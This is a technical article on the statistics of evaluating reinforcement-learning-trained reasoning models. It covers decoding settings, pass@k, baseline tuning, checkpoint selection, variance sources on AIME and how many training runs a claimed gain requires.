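### Samples, temperature and token limits

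The test-time budget needs the same care. Temperature sets how random the model's choice of each token is, and top-p restricts that choice to the most likely tokens, whose probabilities together reach p. The token limit cuts off long answers, which then usually count as wrong. Papers differ widely on these settings. On AIME, Cui and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens at a temperature of 0.6, while *PreSO* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) allowed 38,912 at 0.7. A model that needs 10,000 tokens for a hard problem would fail it under the first limit but might solve it under the second.

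Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested published checkpoints with matched decoding budgets, one checker, one family of prompts and 32 answers per problem. These are their AIME 2024 results:

| Checkpoint | Published measure | Published score | Retested (avg@32) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | pass@1 | 48.1 | 45.6 |
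| Open-RS3-1.5B | pass@1 | 46.7 | 30.9 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | pass@1 | 43.1 | 38.5 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | pass@1 from 5 answers | 39.3 | 31.5 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | avg@32 | 72.6 | 66.5 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | avg@64 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | avg@32 | 50.0 | 51.6 |

Six of the seven scores fell. Open-RS3 dropped from second to last among the four 1.5-billion-parameter models. Its published score of 46.7% is 14 problems out of 30, which is consistent with a single pass over the test, so luck may explain part of the drop. Luck is a less convincing explanation for Polaris, which fell by 6 points even though both its scores are averages over 32 answers. Something else about the set-up, such as the prompt or the decoding settings, probably differed.

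The retests sometimes raised scores. The Nemotron model gained 6.4 points on AMC 2023, another contest, and lost 8.7 on a test called Minerva. Tu and colleagues warn that some of these gaps mix differences in metric and budget with real differences between models, and they use the table only as evidence of how sensitive scores are to the evaluation. The table covers only trained checkpoints, so it can't show how much of any model's improvement came from training. Tu and colleagues also conclude more broadly that several well-known gains shrink or disappear under matched conditions, which requires scores from before and after training in the same set-up.

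Identical settings can still favour one model over the other. Reinforcement learning often makes a model more certain of its next token, so a high temperature may harm the trained model's results less than the starting model's. Researchers can avoid this by choosing each model's temperature on problems outside the test set, or by reporting results at several temperatures.

Comparing methods across a range of token limits is fairer than comparing them at one. PreSO trains a model to match the internal states it would have if it had seen a hint. Models trained this way write long answers, so a comparison at a single generous limit might have favored them. Yang and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy at limits from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. PreSO was the most accurate throughout, and with 4,000 tokens it matched the accuracy that its strongest rival reached only with more.

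### pass@k with many attempts

The number of attempts matters most for pass@k, which rises with k even if the model stays the same. Tu and colleagues describe a recurring practice of reporting pass@k for trained models while giving the starting models far fewer attempts. Such a comparison gives little evidence of what training changed.

When two models get the same number of attempts per problem, k, the result of the comparison can depend on k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue and colleagues, 2025) compared trained and starting models in this way. According to Tu and colleagues' summary, the gap between them often shrank when both got the same large number of attempts. An example shows how the gap can shrink and even reverse. Suppose half the problems on a test are moderately hard and half are very hard. The starting model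 succeeds in 40% of its attempts at the moderately hard problems and 2% of its attempts at the very hard ones. Training raises the first figure to 80% but lowers the second to 0.1%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Starting model's pass@k | Trained model's pass@k |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 21% | 40% |
| 4 | 47% | 50% |
| 8 | 57% | 50% |
| 128 | 96% | 56% |

The trained model is much better for a user who wants one answer, but the starting model overtakes it when both get enough attempts, as in Yeo and colleagues' GRPO run. On this view, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model choose more reliably among solutions it could already find.

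Other researchers have found exceptions or objected to the measure, and Tu and colleagues review several of them. In ProRL, Mingjie Liu and colleagues trained for much longer, with periodic resets and limits on how far the model could drift. They reported that the trained model found solutions that sampling from the starting model did not, and that it improved most where the starting model had struggled. Andre He and colleagues found that GRPO tends to reinforce answers that are already likely. When they added a reward for unlikely correct answers and trained for longer, their model proved more theorems over many attempts.

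Wen and colleagues questioned pass@k because it gives credit for right answers reached by bad reasoning. When they also required a valid chain of reasoning, the benefit of training often looked larger. The objection is serious for AIME, where random guessing succeeds about once in a thousand tries and so would have a pass@1024 of 64%. In the example above, the trained model's 0.1% success rate on very hard problems is no better than guessing, yet it contributes 6 of the 56 points at k = 128.

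A related measure is the number of problems that the starting model failed and a trained model solves. Cui and colleagues collected held-out problems that the starting model had failed 16 times in a row. Their method, PSRA, then solved 26% of them, and GRPO solved 17%. These results help compare the two methods, but they don't show that either learned to solve problems the starting model couldn't. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt will still fail 16 times in a row 44% of the time. The comparison lacks a control in which the starting model gets as many new attempts at these problems as the trained models got.

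### Tuning the rival

Researchers usually know their own method best and try many settings for it, but run the rival method with its defaults. Suppose the new method and GRPO are equally good on average, and each method's true accuracy varies across settings according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 3 settings is then on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 10 is 1.54 above, and the best of 20 is 1.87 above. A researcher who tries 20 settings for the new method and one for GRPO will find an average lead of about 3.7 points. Trying three for GRPO cuts the lead to about 2.0. In both cases the gain in accuracy is real, but it comes from trying more settings rather than from a better method.

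Few papers report how much tuning each method received. Cui and colleagues do so for most of the baselines they compare with PSRA. They started with the settings in each baseline's paper or public code, changed the rollout budget and number of updates to match PSRA's, made three tuning runs, and kept the configuration that did best on held-out validation problems. They explain that these methods are sensitive to their settings and that results vary a lot from run to run.

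This is better than usual practice, but three runs are only enough to try three values of the learning rate, with none left for other settings. Cui and colleagues also don't report how many tuning runs PSRA itself got. And if the best tuning run also supplies the final score, a rival may benefit from three chances at a lucky run. It would be cleaner to use the tuning runs only to choose settings, then train every method again from the start.

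GRPO, the baseline that most readers will look at first, was not tuned separately. It used the same learning rate, batch size, number of steps and penalty for drifting from the starting model as PSRA. This isolates the effect of PSRA's additions at those settings, but the settings may not be the best ones for GRPO. With them, GRPO raised the 7-billion-parameter model's mathematics average by only 0.7 points. PSRA finished 2.3 points above GRPO but only 1.2 above HINT, the best of the tuned baselines. HINT may be a better method than GRPO, so the smaller margin doesn't prove that GRPO was badly tuned. A small sweep of GRPO's learning rate would help to show whether it was.

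Copying a rival method's published settings has some merit, because its inventors had every reason to tune it well and a competitor who copies them can't be suspected of choosing bad ones. But those settings were tuned for a particular model, dataset and budget, and the best setting can change with the budget alone, as Cheng, Xie and colleagues found for group size. Once Cui and colleagues had changed the number of rollouts and updates, the published settings were only a starting point for tuning. Copied settings are most convincing when the rest of the experiment is copied too and the new run roughly reproduces the published score.

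Copying published scores is riskier, because the test may differ as well as the training. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) takes most of its baseline scores from earlier papers. Its method, MCGPO, trains models to act over many turns, for example to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with MCGPO succeeded on 93.65% of those tasks, 21 points above the copied score for GRPO. Zhang and colleagues also trained GraphGPO, the method that MCGPO extends, under the same conditions, and it reached 92.60%. The comparison with GraphGPO is the one that measures what MCGPO adds, which is about one point.

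Methods can also differ in the information they receive. PreSO's hints came from GPT-5.5, a far stronger model than those being trained. Yang and colleagues gave the same hints to two competing methods that can use them, OPSD and RLSD. Both reached similar peak scores when given full solutions instead, as in their original versions. GRPO cannot use hints, so comparing it with PreSO mixes the effect of the method with the effect of outside help. This is less worrying because PreSO averaged 30.3 when the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, wrote its own hints, slightly above the 29.4 it averaged with GPT-5.5's hints.

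### Which checkpoint to report

A training run produces many checkpoints, and researchers often test them all and report the highest score. This overstates the result even if every checkpoint is equally good, because the highest score tends to come from the luckiest one. Suppose a model has a 25% chance of solving each of AIME's 30 problems. Its average score over 32 attempts per problem (avg@32) then has a standard error of √(0.25 × 0.75/960), or 1.4 points. With ten such checkpoints and independent errors, the highest score will be too high by an average of 1.54 × 1.4, or about 2.15 points.

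Real checkpoints differ in quality, so part of the top scorer's lead is usually real. If true accuracy also varies with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the highest of ten scores will be about 3.0 points above the average, and half of that will be luck. The calculation is similar for tuning, except that a better setting produces a better model, while the lucky part of a checkpoint's score disappears on retesting.

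If two methods have the same number of checkpoints and equally noisy scores, the bias cancels on average. It doesn't cancel when one method has more checkpoints or a more erratic training curve, or when a method is compared with the starting model, which gets only one score.

The main results of Yang and colleagues use the highest score across checkpoints, taken separately for each of five tests. A method's average can therefore combine five different checkpoints and describe no actual model. Their appendix also gives scores for the last checkpoint, after 500 steps, which makes it possible to see the effect. These are the averages for Qwen3-8B:

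| Method | Highest scores | Last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting model | 36.9 | 36.9 |
| GRPO | 39.5 | 38.8 |
| OPSD | 38.8 | 26.2 |
| RLSD | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| RLCSD | 40.2 | 38.6 |
| PreSO | 46.9 | 46.9 |

Reporting the highest scores instead of those from the last checkpoint understated the new method's lead over its best rival. PreSO leads by 6.4 points on the highest scores and 7.4 on the last ones, and its lead also widens on the two smaller models. But GRPO's improvement over the starting model shrinks when the last scores are used, falling from 2.2 points to 1.0 on Qwen3-4B.

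Reporting the last checkpoint can also skew a comparison. OPSD improved early and then collapsed to 10.7 points below the starting model. Anyone using it in practice would have stopped sooner, and perhaps a lower learning rate would have prevented the collapse. Yang and colleagues gave every method the same optimiser and batch size, so their results can't rule this out. The last checkpoint is the right one for measuring what 500 steps of each method produce, but to measure what each method can achieve with sensible stopping, the researcher should choose the checkpoint on validation problems and then test it once on AIME. An older AIME paper could provide the validation problems and a newer one the test. If the checkpoint were chosen on the test problems instead, sampling fresh answers from it would remove the luck of the first sample, but the choice would still favour whichever checkpoint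 happened to suit those 30 problems.

Yang and colleagues also compared the available checkpoints closest to 4 and 8 hours of training, so they could not pick each method's best checkpoint. On Qwen3-8B, PreSO led RLSD by 40.6 to 38.7 after 4 hours and by 45.5 to 38.5 after 8. Checkpoint selection therefore does not explain PreSO's advantage, although most of that advantage appears only late in training.

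Zhang and colleagues averaged scores over a fixed window of checkpoints. They trained for 250 updates, tested every five updates on the same 128 tasks, and took the mean of the last five tests for both MCGPO and GraphGPO. They then averaged this mean over three training runs per method. A single test, with one attempt per task and a success rate of about 93%, has a standard error of up to 2.3 points from sampling luck. Averaging five tests reduces that to about 1.0. Picking the best of the last ten tests could have inflated each run's score by 3.5 points, which is more than MCGPO's average lead over GraphGPO of 0.5 to 1.5 points in the four main comparisons.

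The mean score of the last five checkpoints is a good summary of where training ended up, though it isn't the score of any one model that a user could run. It works only if the researcher fixes the number of checkpoints before seeing the curves, since choosing between the last five and the last ten afterwards would again let the researcher pick the better result.

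## Where the randomness in a score comes from: sampled answers, problems, training runs and hardware

Two research groups could use identical settings, including the training budget and the rule for choosing a checkpoint, and still publish different scores for the same method. Each group samples its own answers and has only one of many possible training runs. They may also test on different problems, and their GPUs may round numbers differently. These sources of randomness need different remedies, so it helps to know which one contributes most before deciding what to repeat.

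### The variance of a mean score

Suppose a researcher trains a method s times, tests each checkpoint on the same n problems and samples k answers to every problem. The score is the average of all s × n × k results. Its variance, which is the square of its standard error, is

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{s} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{problem}}}{n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run×problem}}}{s\,n} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{s\,n\,k}$$

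*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) uses this formula for small game-playing agents, with maps in place of problems. The run variance measures how much the checkpoints differ in overall ability, and the problem variance measures how much the problems differ in difficulty. The interaction covers cases where one run learns a kind of problem that another doesn't. The answer variance is the variation that remains when the same checkpoint answers the same problem again.

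The run term isn't divided by n because a training run affects all the problems at once. If a run goes badly, testing it on more problems only measures its low score more precisely. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, also notes that training seeds, unlike the seeds used to sample answers, don't act independently on each question.

| What the researcher adds | Run term | Problem term | Interaction | Answer term |
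| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers per problem | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Shrinks |
| Problems | Unchanged | Shrinks | Shrinks | Shrinks |
| Training runs | Shrinks | Unchanged | Shrinks | Shrinks |

Estimating all four variances requires at least two runs, two problems and two answers to each problem from each run. Reveron-Fonseca used 30 training runs of each agent, 64 test maps and three repeats of every test. For the simpler agent, which had to find a ball with no memory of what it had seen, the variances were 0.0032 for runs, 0.0911 for maps, 0.0184 for the interaction and 0.1313 for repeats. Testing one run of this agent once on each of the 64 maps gives a score with a standard error of 8.3 points. Testing it ten times on each map lowers the error to 7.2, using ten times as many maps lowers it to 6.0, and averaging over ten training runs lowers it to 4.4. The proportions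 will be different for language models, but the calculation is the same.

### A worked example on AIME 2024

Many published small reasoning models start from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which learned to reason by imitating answers from DeepSeek's much larger R1. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested it ten times on AIME 2024, with one answer per problem each time. Its mean score was 28.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across the ten tests.

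Only the sampled answers changed from pass to pass, so the standard deviation of 4.8 points is answer noise. Squaring it gives a variance of 0.048² = 0.0023. This is the answer variance divided by the 30 problems, so the answer variance is 0.0023 × 30 = 0.069. With 32 answers per problem, the standard error from answer noise falls to 4.8/√32, or 0.85 points.

The spread in difficulty follows from the mean score and the variance from sampled answers. One sampled answer to a randomly chosen problem scores 1 with probability 0.287 and 0 otherwise, so its variance is 0.287 × 0.713 = 0.205. Sampled answers account for 0.069 of this, and differences between problems account for the other 0.136. On a test of 30 problems, those differences give a standard error of √(0.136/30), or 6.7 percentage points. This figure includes both the problem term and the interaction, because data from a single checkpoint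 can't separate them.

At avg@32, the two sources combine to give a standard error of √(6.7² + 0.85²) = 6.8 points, almost all of it from the draw of problems. The standard error of a single pass is 8.3 points, and even an unlimited number of answers per problem would reduce it by less than a fifth. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split and gives an example in which the chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and sampling answers contributes two-thirds of the variance of a single pass. For R1-Distill on AIME, it contributes only a third, because more of the problems are ones the model nearly always or nearly never solves.

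Miller also warns against treating repeated answers to one problem as independent data. Here, that would give a standard error of √(0.205/960), or 1.5 points, which is too large for a claim about these 30 problems and far too small for a claim about contest problems in general.

The 4.8 is a rough estimate of the standard deviation because it comes from only ten passes. But Hochlehnert and colleagues also tested nine models trained from R1-Distill by reinforcement learning. Pooling all ten models gives 5.4 points of answer noise per pass and 6.4 points from the problems, similar to the results for R1-Distill alone. A researcher who has kept the individual answers can estimate the answer noise more precisely by computing the variance for each problem and then averaging. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five passes, this estimate had about 500 times less variance than one based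 on the five total scores.

*Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (Yang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) combined the weights of two checkpoints from one training run. The resulting model, SURGE, scored 54.17% on AIME 2024, against 50.83% for the best of the run's 19 tested checkpoints. Each score averages four answers per problem, so the gain is 4 more correct answers out of 120. If scores based on one answer per problem have a standard deviation of 5 to 6 points, the difference between two four-answer averages has a standard error of about 4 points from sampled answers alone. The AIME result is therefore weak evidence. SURGE also beat both of the checkpoints it combined on all nine mathematics tests, which is more persuasive.

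### Twenty passes with nine models

Hochlehnert and colleagues reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 points from 20 passes each with R1-Distill-1.5B, five models trained from it by reinforcement learning, and three 7-billion-parameter models. If the answers were independent, the standard deviation couldn't be as high as 15 points. A problem that the model solves with probability p contributes a variance of p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so the standard deviation of the score on a pass over 30 problems is at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. For the 40 problems of AMC 2023, which they also used, the limit is 7.9 points.

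They may have meant the distance between the best and worst passes. A graph caption gives variation of up to 15 points on AIME, and the introduction mentions double-digit swings. Twenty passes with a standard deviation of 4 points would typically span about 15 points. This reading doesn't fit perfectly either, because the paper's later results for the same family of models give standard deviations of about 5 to 8 points, which would imply ranges of roughly 17 to 29 points. The later figures are safer to use. The largest on AIME 2024 is 8.9, just under the limit.

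Two of the later standard deviations for MATH-500 do exceed the limit, which is 2.2 points for 500 problems. Over three passes, one model has a standard deviation of 5.5 points and another has 6.5. Unless these are errors, something must have affected many answers in the same pass.

Hochlehnert and colleagues tested how many passes are enough by repeatedly drawing between one and ten of them and averaging each draw. The averages were still very unstable with two passes and much steadier with ten, so they recommend at least ten for small tests. For R1-Distill, ten passes leave a standard error of 1.5 points. The difference between two such models has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a gain of less than about 4 points, such as the two-point gains many papers claim, is hard to distinguish from luck.

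### Which gains survived the retest

Hochlehnert and colleagues then retested published models using the same software, tuned the settings for each model, and ran each AIME test ten times. This table shows the gains over R1-Distill-1.5B, which scored 28.7 on AIME 2024 and 22.3 on AIME 2025. Each standard error combines the answer noise of R1-Distill-1.5B and the model compared with it.

| Model | AIME 2024 gain | Standard error | AIME 2025 gain | Standard error |
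| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1-Exact | −4.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| L1-Max | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.3 | 2.3 |
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | 2.4 | −1.0 | 2.1 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 2.0 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 2.6 | 8.0 | 2.1 |

Six of the nine models show no clear gain on either test. Two of these, the L1 models, weren't expected to improve because their training aimed at shorter answers. STILL-3 gained on AIME 2024 but not clearly on AIME 2025. FastCuRL's gain shrank to a little over two standard errors on AIME 2025. Only DeepScaleR improved by about the same amount on both, and Hochlehnert and colleagues identify it as the only model with robust gains across their tests.

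This seems to contradict their headline graph, in which every improvement, including DeepScaleR's, falls within the spread of R1-Distill's own scores. But the graph compares averages with the spread of single passes. DeepScaleR's average is 1.7 standard deviations above R1-Distill's, so a lucky single pass by R1-Distill could match it. Each average covers ten passes, however, and the difference between the two averages is more than three standard errors. The graph is a good argument against trusting one pass, but it understates how well the better models did.

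### Temperature, prompts and token limits

Some differences between evaluations come from settings rather than chance. Sampling more answers doesn't average these out, because every answer shares the same setting. Hochlehnert and colleagues varied several of them:

| What they varied | Largest effect reported |
| --- | --- |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
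| Computing cluster, five in all | Up to 8 points on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation software, two packages | 0 and 4.5 points on AIME 2024, for two models |

Higher temperatures generally gave higher accuracy but less stable scores. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get a steadier score. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, it always gives its more likely answer, so it gets half the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. This removes the noise from sampling answers but raises the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4. The score on these questions is then the same on every run, but it is a worse guide to how the model would do on others.

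Lower token limits reduced accuracy. Among three prompt formats, instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template and worst with no template.

The effects of hardware and software are harder to separate from chance. If single passes have a standard deviation of 6 points, the average of ten has a standard error of 1.9, and five such averages from identical clusters would typically span about 4 points. The largest difference between clusters was 8 points for an Open-RS model, which is at the edge of the range expected from chance, and 6 points for R1-Distill-7B, which is within that range. The 4.5-point difference between software packages could also be chance, because it comes from only three passes with each. These experiments are a reason to test competing models on the same system, but they don't establish that changing clusters moves a score by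 8 points.

### Why identical settings can give different answers

Neither fixing the random seed nor setting the temperature to zero guarantees the same output on GPUs. *A Sober Look* cites the known hardware sensitivity of the software that runs the models, and *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists hardware nondeterminism alongside sampling as a source of variability.

The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting first gives 1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters needs more than a billion additions for each token, and a GPU divides them among thousands of small processors. How it divides them can depend on the type of GPU, the software version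 and the batch size, which is the number of requests it handles together. An evaluation program usually batches whatever requests are waiting, so the batch size changes with timing.

The resulting differences in token probabilities are tiny and usually harmless. But occasionally two tokens are almost tied, or the random draw falls almost exactly on the boundary between them, and the model picks a different token and continues from there. This has many chances to happen in an answer of 10,000 tokens. The same thing happens during training, where a different rollout leads to a different weight update and eventually a different model.

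If the rounding differences favour neither right nor wrong answers, they act like extra sampling noise, so they belong to the answer term and their effect shrinks as k grows. The effect of a lasting difference between machines would not shrink, because it affects every answer produced on the same machine. Running both methods on the same hardware and software should remove most of it from the comparison.

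Training runs can be repeated exactly in simpler conditions. Reveron-Fonseca retrained six small agents on a laptop processor and got identical weights each time. Exact repetition helps with finding bugs, but it doesn't make a score more representative, because it repeats the same lucky or unlucky draw.

### Repeating the test is not repeating the training

Repeated evaluations use a single checkpoint, so s stays at 1 in the formula. Sampling 32,000 answers per problem instead of 32 therefore doesn't shrink the run term or the interaction term.

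Yeo and colleagues report both repeated training runs and repeated tests in the appendix to their EAPO paper. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO three times and tested the three checkpoints on AIME 2026. The avg@32 scores had a mean of 9.2 and a standard deviation of 1.7. They also tested the GRPO checkpoint from their main experiment three times, which gave a mean of 9.1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The second result alone would suggest that GRPO's score is known to within about half a point, because it leaves out the variation between training runs.

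The 1.7 points include answer noise, because each checkpoint was tested with its own sampled answers. Removing that noise leaves √(1.7² − 0.5²), or 1.6 points, from training. But a standard deviation calculated from three values is very unreliable. For EntropyAdv, one of the rival methods, the standard deviation on the same test was 0.4 points between training runs and 0.7 between evaluation repeats. Since the first figure also includes answer noise, it can be smaller only by chance if that noise is similar across checkpoints. Pooling all six methods over four tests gives 0.9 points between training runs and 0.5 between evaluation repeats, which leaves about 0.7 from training.

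The extra training runs considerably strengthen the case for EAPO. Averaged over three runs, EAPO scored 20.2 on AIME 2024 and RLRT, the best rival, scored 13.2, each with a standard deviation of 0.7 between runs. The lead was smaller in the main results, 20.2 to 15.3, which came from one run of each method.

The GRPO checkpoint that scored 10.4 on AIME 2025 in the main results averaged 12.8 when Yeo and colleagues repeated the evaluation several times. The gap is four times the standard deviation between the repeats, so something besides the sampled answers may have differed between the two evaluations.

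In another experiment in the paper, Yeo and colleagues plotted accuracy for models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, with error bars of one standard error. They calculated the bars from the variation between the 32 passes, so the bars reflect only the randomness in sampling answers. Training each model again could move the points by more than the bars suggest.

### Are the 30 problems a sample or the whole subject?

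For R1-Distill at avg@32, randomness in the sampled answers alone gives a 95% interval of about ±1.7 points. Including the randomness in which problems were chosen widens it to about ±13 points. The right interval depends on what the score is meant to measure.

Miller treats a test's questions as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population, which the researcher uses to estimate the model's underlying skill. On this view, the error bar should always include the variance that comes from which questions were sampled.

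Many published error bars leave out the variation that comes from the choice of problems. The standard deviations in *A Sober Look* and both kinds of repeat in the EAPO paper measure only how much scores vary on the same problems. Wang criticises the designers of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, for this omission and calls their confidence intervals incorrect. In Wang's view, a fixed set of questions is rarely of interest in itself. Exceptions include a driving test with published questions, where the aim is to learn those answers, and a famous open problem that matters in its own right.

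In Wang's example, one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always answers a given question the same way, the second isn't reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

The narrower interval still has some justification. AIME's problem writers choose problems to cover a range of topics and difficulty, so two years' exams probably differ less than two random sets of 30 problems would, and the ±13 may be too wide. A comparison also needs a smaller allowance for the choice of problems than a single score does, because when two models answer the same problems, the difficulty they share cancels out of the difference. Reveron-Fonseca accordingly includes the problem term only for claims about new maps. For the agent without memory, that term alone gives an interval of ±7.4 points with 64 maps, and adding training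 runs can't reduce it.

Still, claims about training methods are almost always about performance on new problems, where the narrow interval can be badly misleading. In the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues, LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with reinforcement learning, scored 30.7 on AIME 2024, up from 20.7 for the starting model. Counting answer noise alone, the standard error of that gain is 1.6 points, so the gain looks beyond doubt. But on AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8 and the starting model 8.7. Overfitting to AIME 2024 may explain more of this than chance differences between the two sets of problems, and no error bar computed from AIME 2024 can account for overfitting. But the narrow interval also ignores those chance differences.

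The wide interval is also only approximate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that the usual normal approximation is inadequate for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. More problems would both narrow the interval and improve the approximation. Estimating R1-Distill's accuracy on AIME-like problems to within 5 points would require about 210 problems, or seven years of AIME exams, and the older exams are the most likely to be in the model's training data.

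## How many training runs a claim needs

The number of runs a claim needs depends mostly on how large the claimed gain is compared with the spread between runs of the same method. Only more runs, not more test problems, reduce the uncertainty this spread causes, and each run takes the full training compute.

Researchers who trained agents on simulated robots and video games were the first to find that results from a few training runs can mislead. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (2018), Henderson and colleagues trained one algorithm ten times with the same settings and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two averages looked like the results of different algorithms. In *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), Colas and colleagues worked out how many runs are needed to compare algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal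 and colleagues argued that studies with only a few runs should report confidence intervals as well as averages.

### Deriving the number of runs

Suppose a researcher trains each of two methods s times, and each method's scores have a standard deviation of σ across runs. Each method's mean score then has a standard error of σ/√s. The variances of the two means add, so the difference between them has a standard error of σ√(2/s).

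The researcher calls a difference significant if it is larger than 1.96 of these standard errors. If the methods are equally good, luck produces a difference that large only 5% of the time. But if the true gain is exactly 1.96 standard errors, the observed difference will fall short of the threshold half the time. To pass it 80% of the time, the true gain must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. This gives

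$$\Delta = (z_\alpha + z_\beta)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/s} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad s = \frac{2(z_\alpha + z_\beta)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

Here Δ is the true gain the study should be able to detect. Setting z_α = 1.96 gives a false alarm rate of 5%, and setting z_β = 0.84 gives a power, or chance of detecting the gain, of 80%. With these values, s is about 15.7σ²/Δ².

In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) uses this formula with a σ of 5 points. Detecting a 5-point gain then takes 16 runs per method, a 3-point gain takes 44, and a 2-point gain takes 99. Halving the gain to be detected quadruples the number of runs. Detecting a 2-point gain between two methods would take 198 runs in total, and Verma notes that almost nobody does that many.

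A study with far fewer runs will usually miss a real gain, and it will exaggerate any gain it does find. Suppose σ is 5 points, the true gain is 2 points and each method gets three runs. The difference between the methods has a standard error of 4.1 points, so it must exceed 8 points in either direction to be significant, even if the researcher knows σ exactly. A difference that large occurs about 8% of the time. Every significant result is at least four times the size of the true gain, and about one in eleven favours the wrong method.

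### When the formula gives one run

If σ is only 0.5 points, the formula gives 0.98 runs for a gain of 2 points, which rounds up to one. The formula treats σ as known, but most studies have to estimate it from the same few runs they compare, and σ can't be estimated from one run per method.

Student's t-distribution allows for this uncertainty. With two runs per method, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 4.30 standard errors, and the power is only 56%. With three, the threshold is 2.78 and the power is 95%. The study therefore needs three runs per method. The correction matters little when the formula already asks for many runs:

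| True gain divided by σ | Example | Runs per method, formula | Runs per method, t-distribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 2 points, σ = 5 | 99 | 100 |
| 0.6 | 3 points, σ = 5 | 44 | 45 |
| 1 | 5 points, σ = 5 | 16 | 17 |
| 2 | 1 point, σ = 0.5 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 points, σ = 0.5 | 1 | 3 |

With 80% power, three runs per method can detect a gain of about 3.1σ, five runs about 2.0σ, and ten runs about 1.3σ.

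Published power figures can be far too high. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared 20 variants of DPO, a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers without generating rollouts. With five runs per variant, it reports 80% power to detect differences of 0.8 standard deviations, which it equates with 1 point, but the t-distribution gives about 20%. Ordinary DPO had a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If the variants varied as much, five runs each could reliably detect only gains of about 4.6 points or more. The paper also used a stricter significance threshold because it made 19 comparisons, which lowers the power further. Its finding that no variant significantly beat DPO is therefore weak evidence against gains of one or two points.

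### Measured spreads between runs

Everything depends on σ, and published estimates of it differ by a factor of ten.

*The Illusion of Diversity* (Fu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with VEPO, a variant that more strongly reinforces correct answers the model rarely produces, and trained each method three times at each of two model sizes. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on programming tasks and compared three nearly identical runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek. The table also includes the repeated runs of Yeo and colleagues and Li's three runs of SGRPO, another GRPO variant.

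| Study | Type of training | What the score measures | Standard deviation between runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fu and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Average of six mathematics tests, avg@32 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| Li | Reinforcement learning (SGRPO) | 1,319 school mathematics problems, one answer each | 0.57 |
| Yeo and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Single tests, avg@32, pooled over six methods | 0.9 |
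| Raoof and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | Averages of several agent benchmarks | 0.8 and 1.0 |
| Kirouane and Petrocheilos | Supervised fine-tuning | 1,000 Greek questions, one answer each | 4.4 |
| Verma | Reinforcement learning | Not specified with the figure | About 5 |

The 4.4 points come entirely from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates written answers. The Greek study used reinforcement learning only at a later stage. Its figure shows that training can vary a lot, but it isn't an estimate of σ for GRPO.

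Averaging over several benchmarks hides some of the spread between runs, because ups and downs on different benchmarks partly cancel. Across the three runs of Raoof and colleagues, scores on three benchmarks had standard deviations of 2.5, 2.1 and 2.6 points, but the average of those benchmarks had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points.

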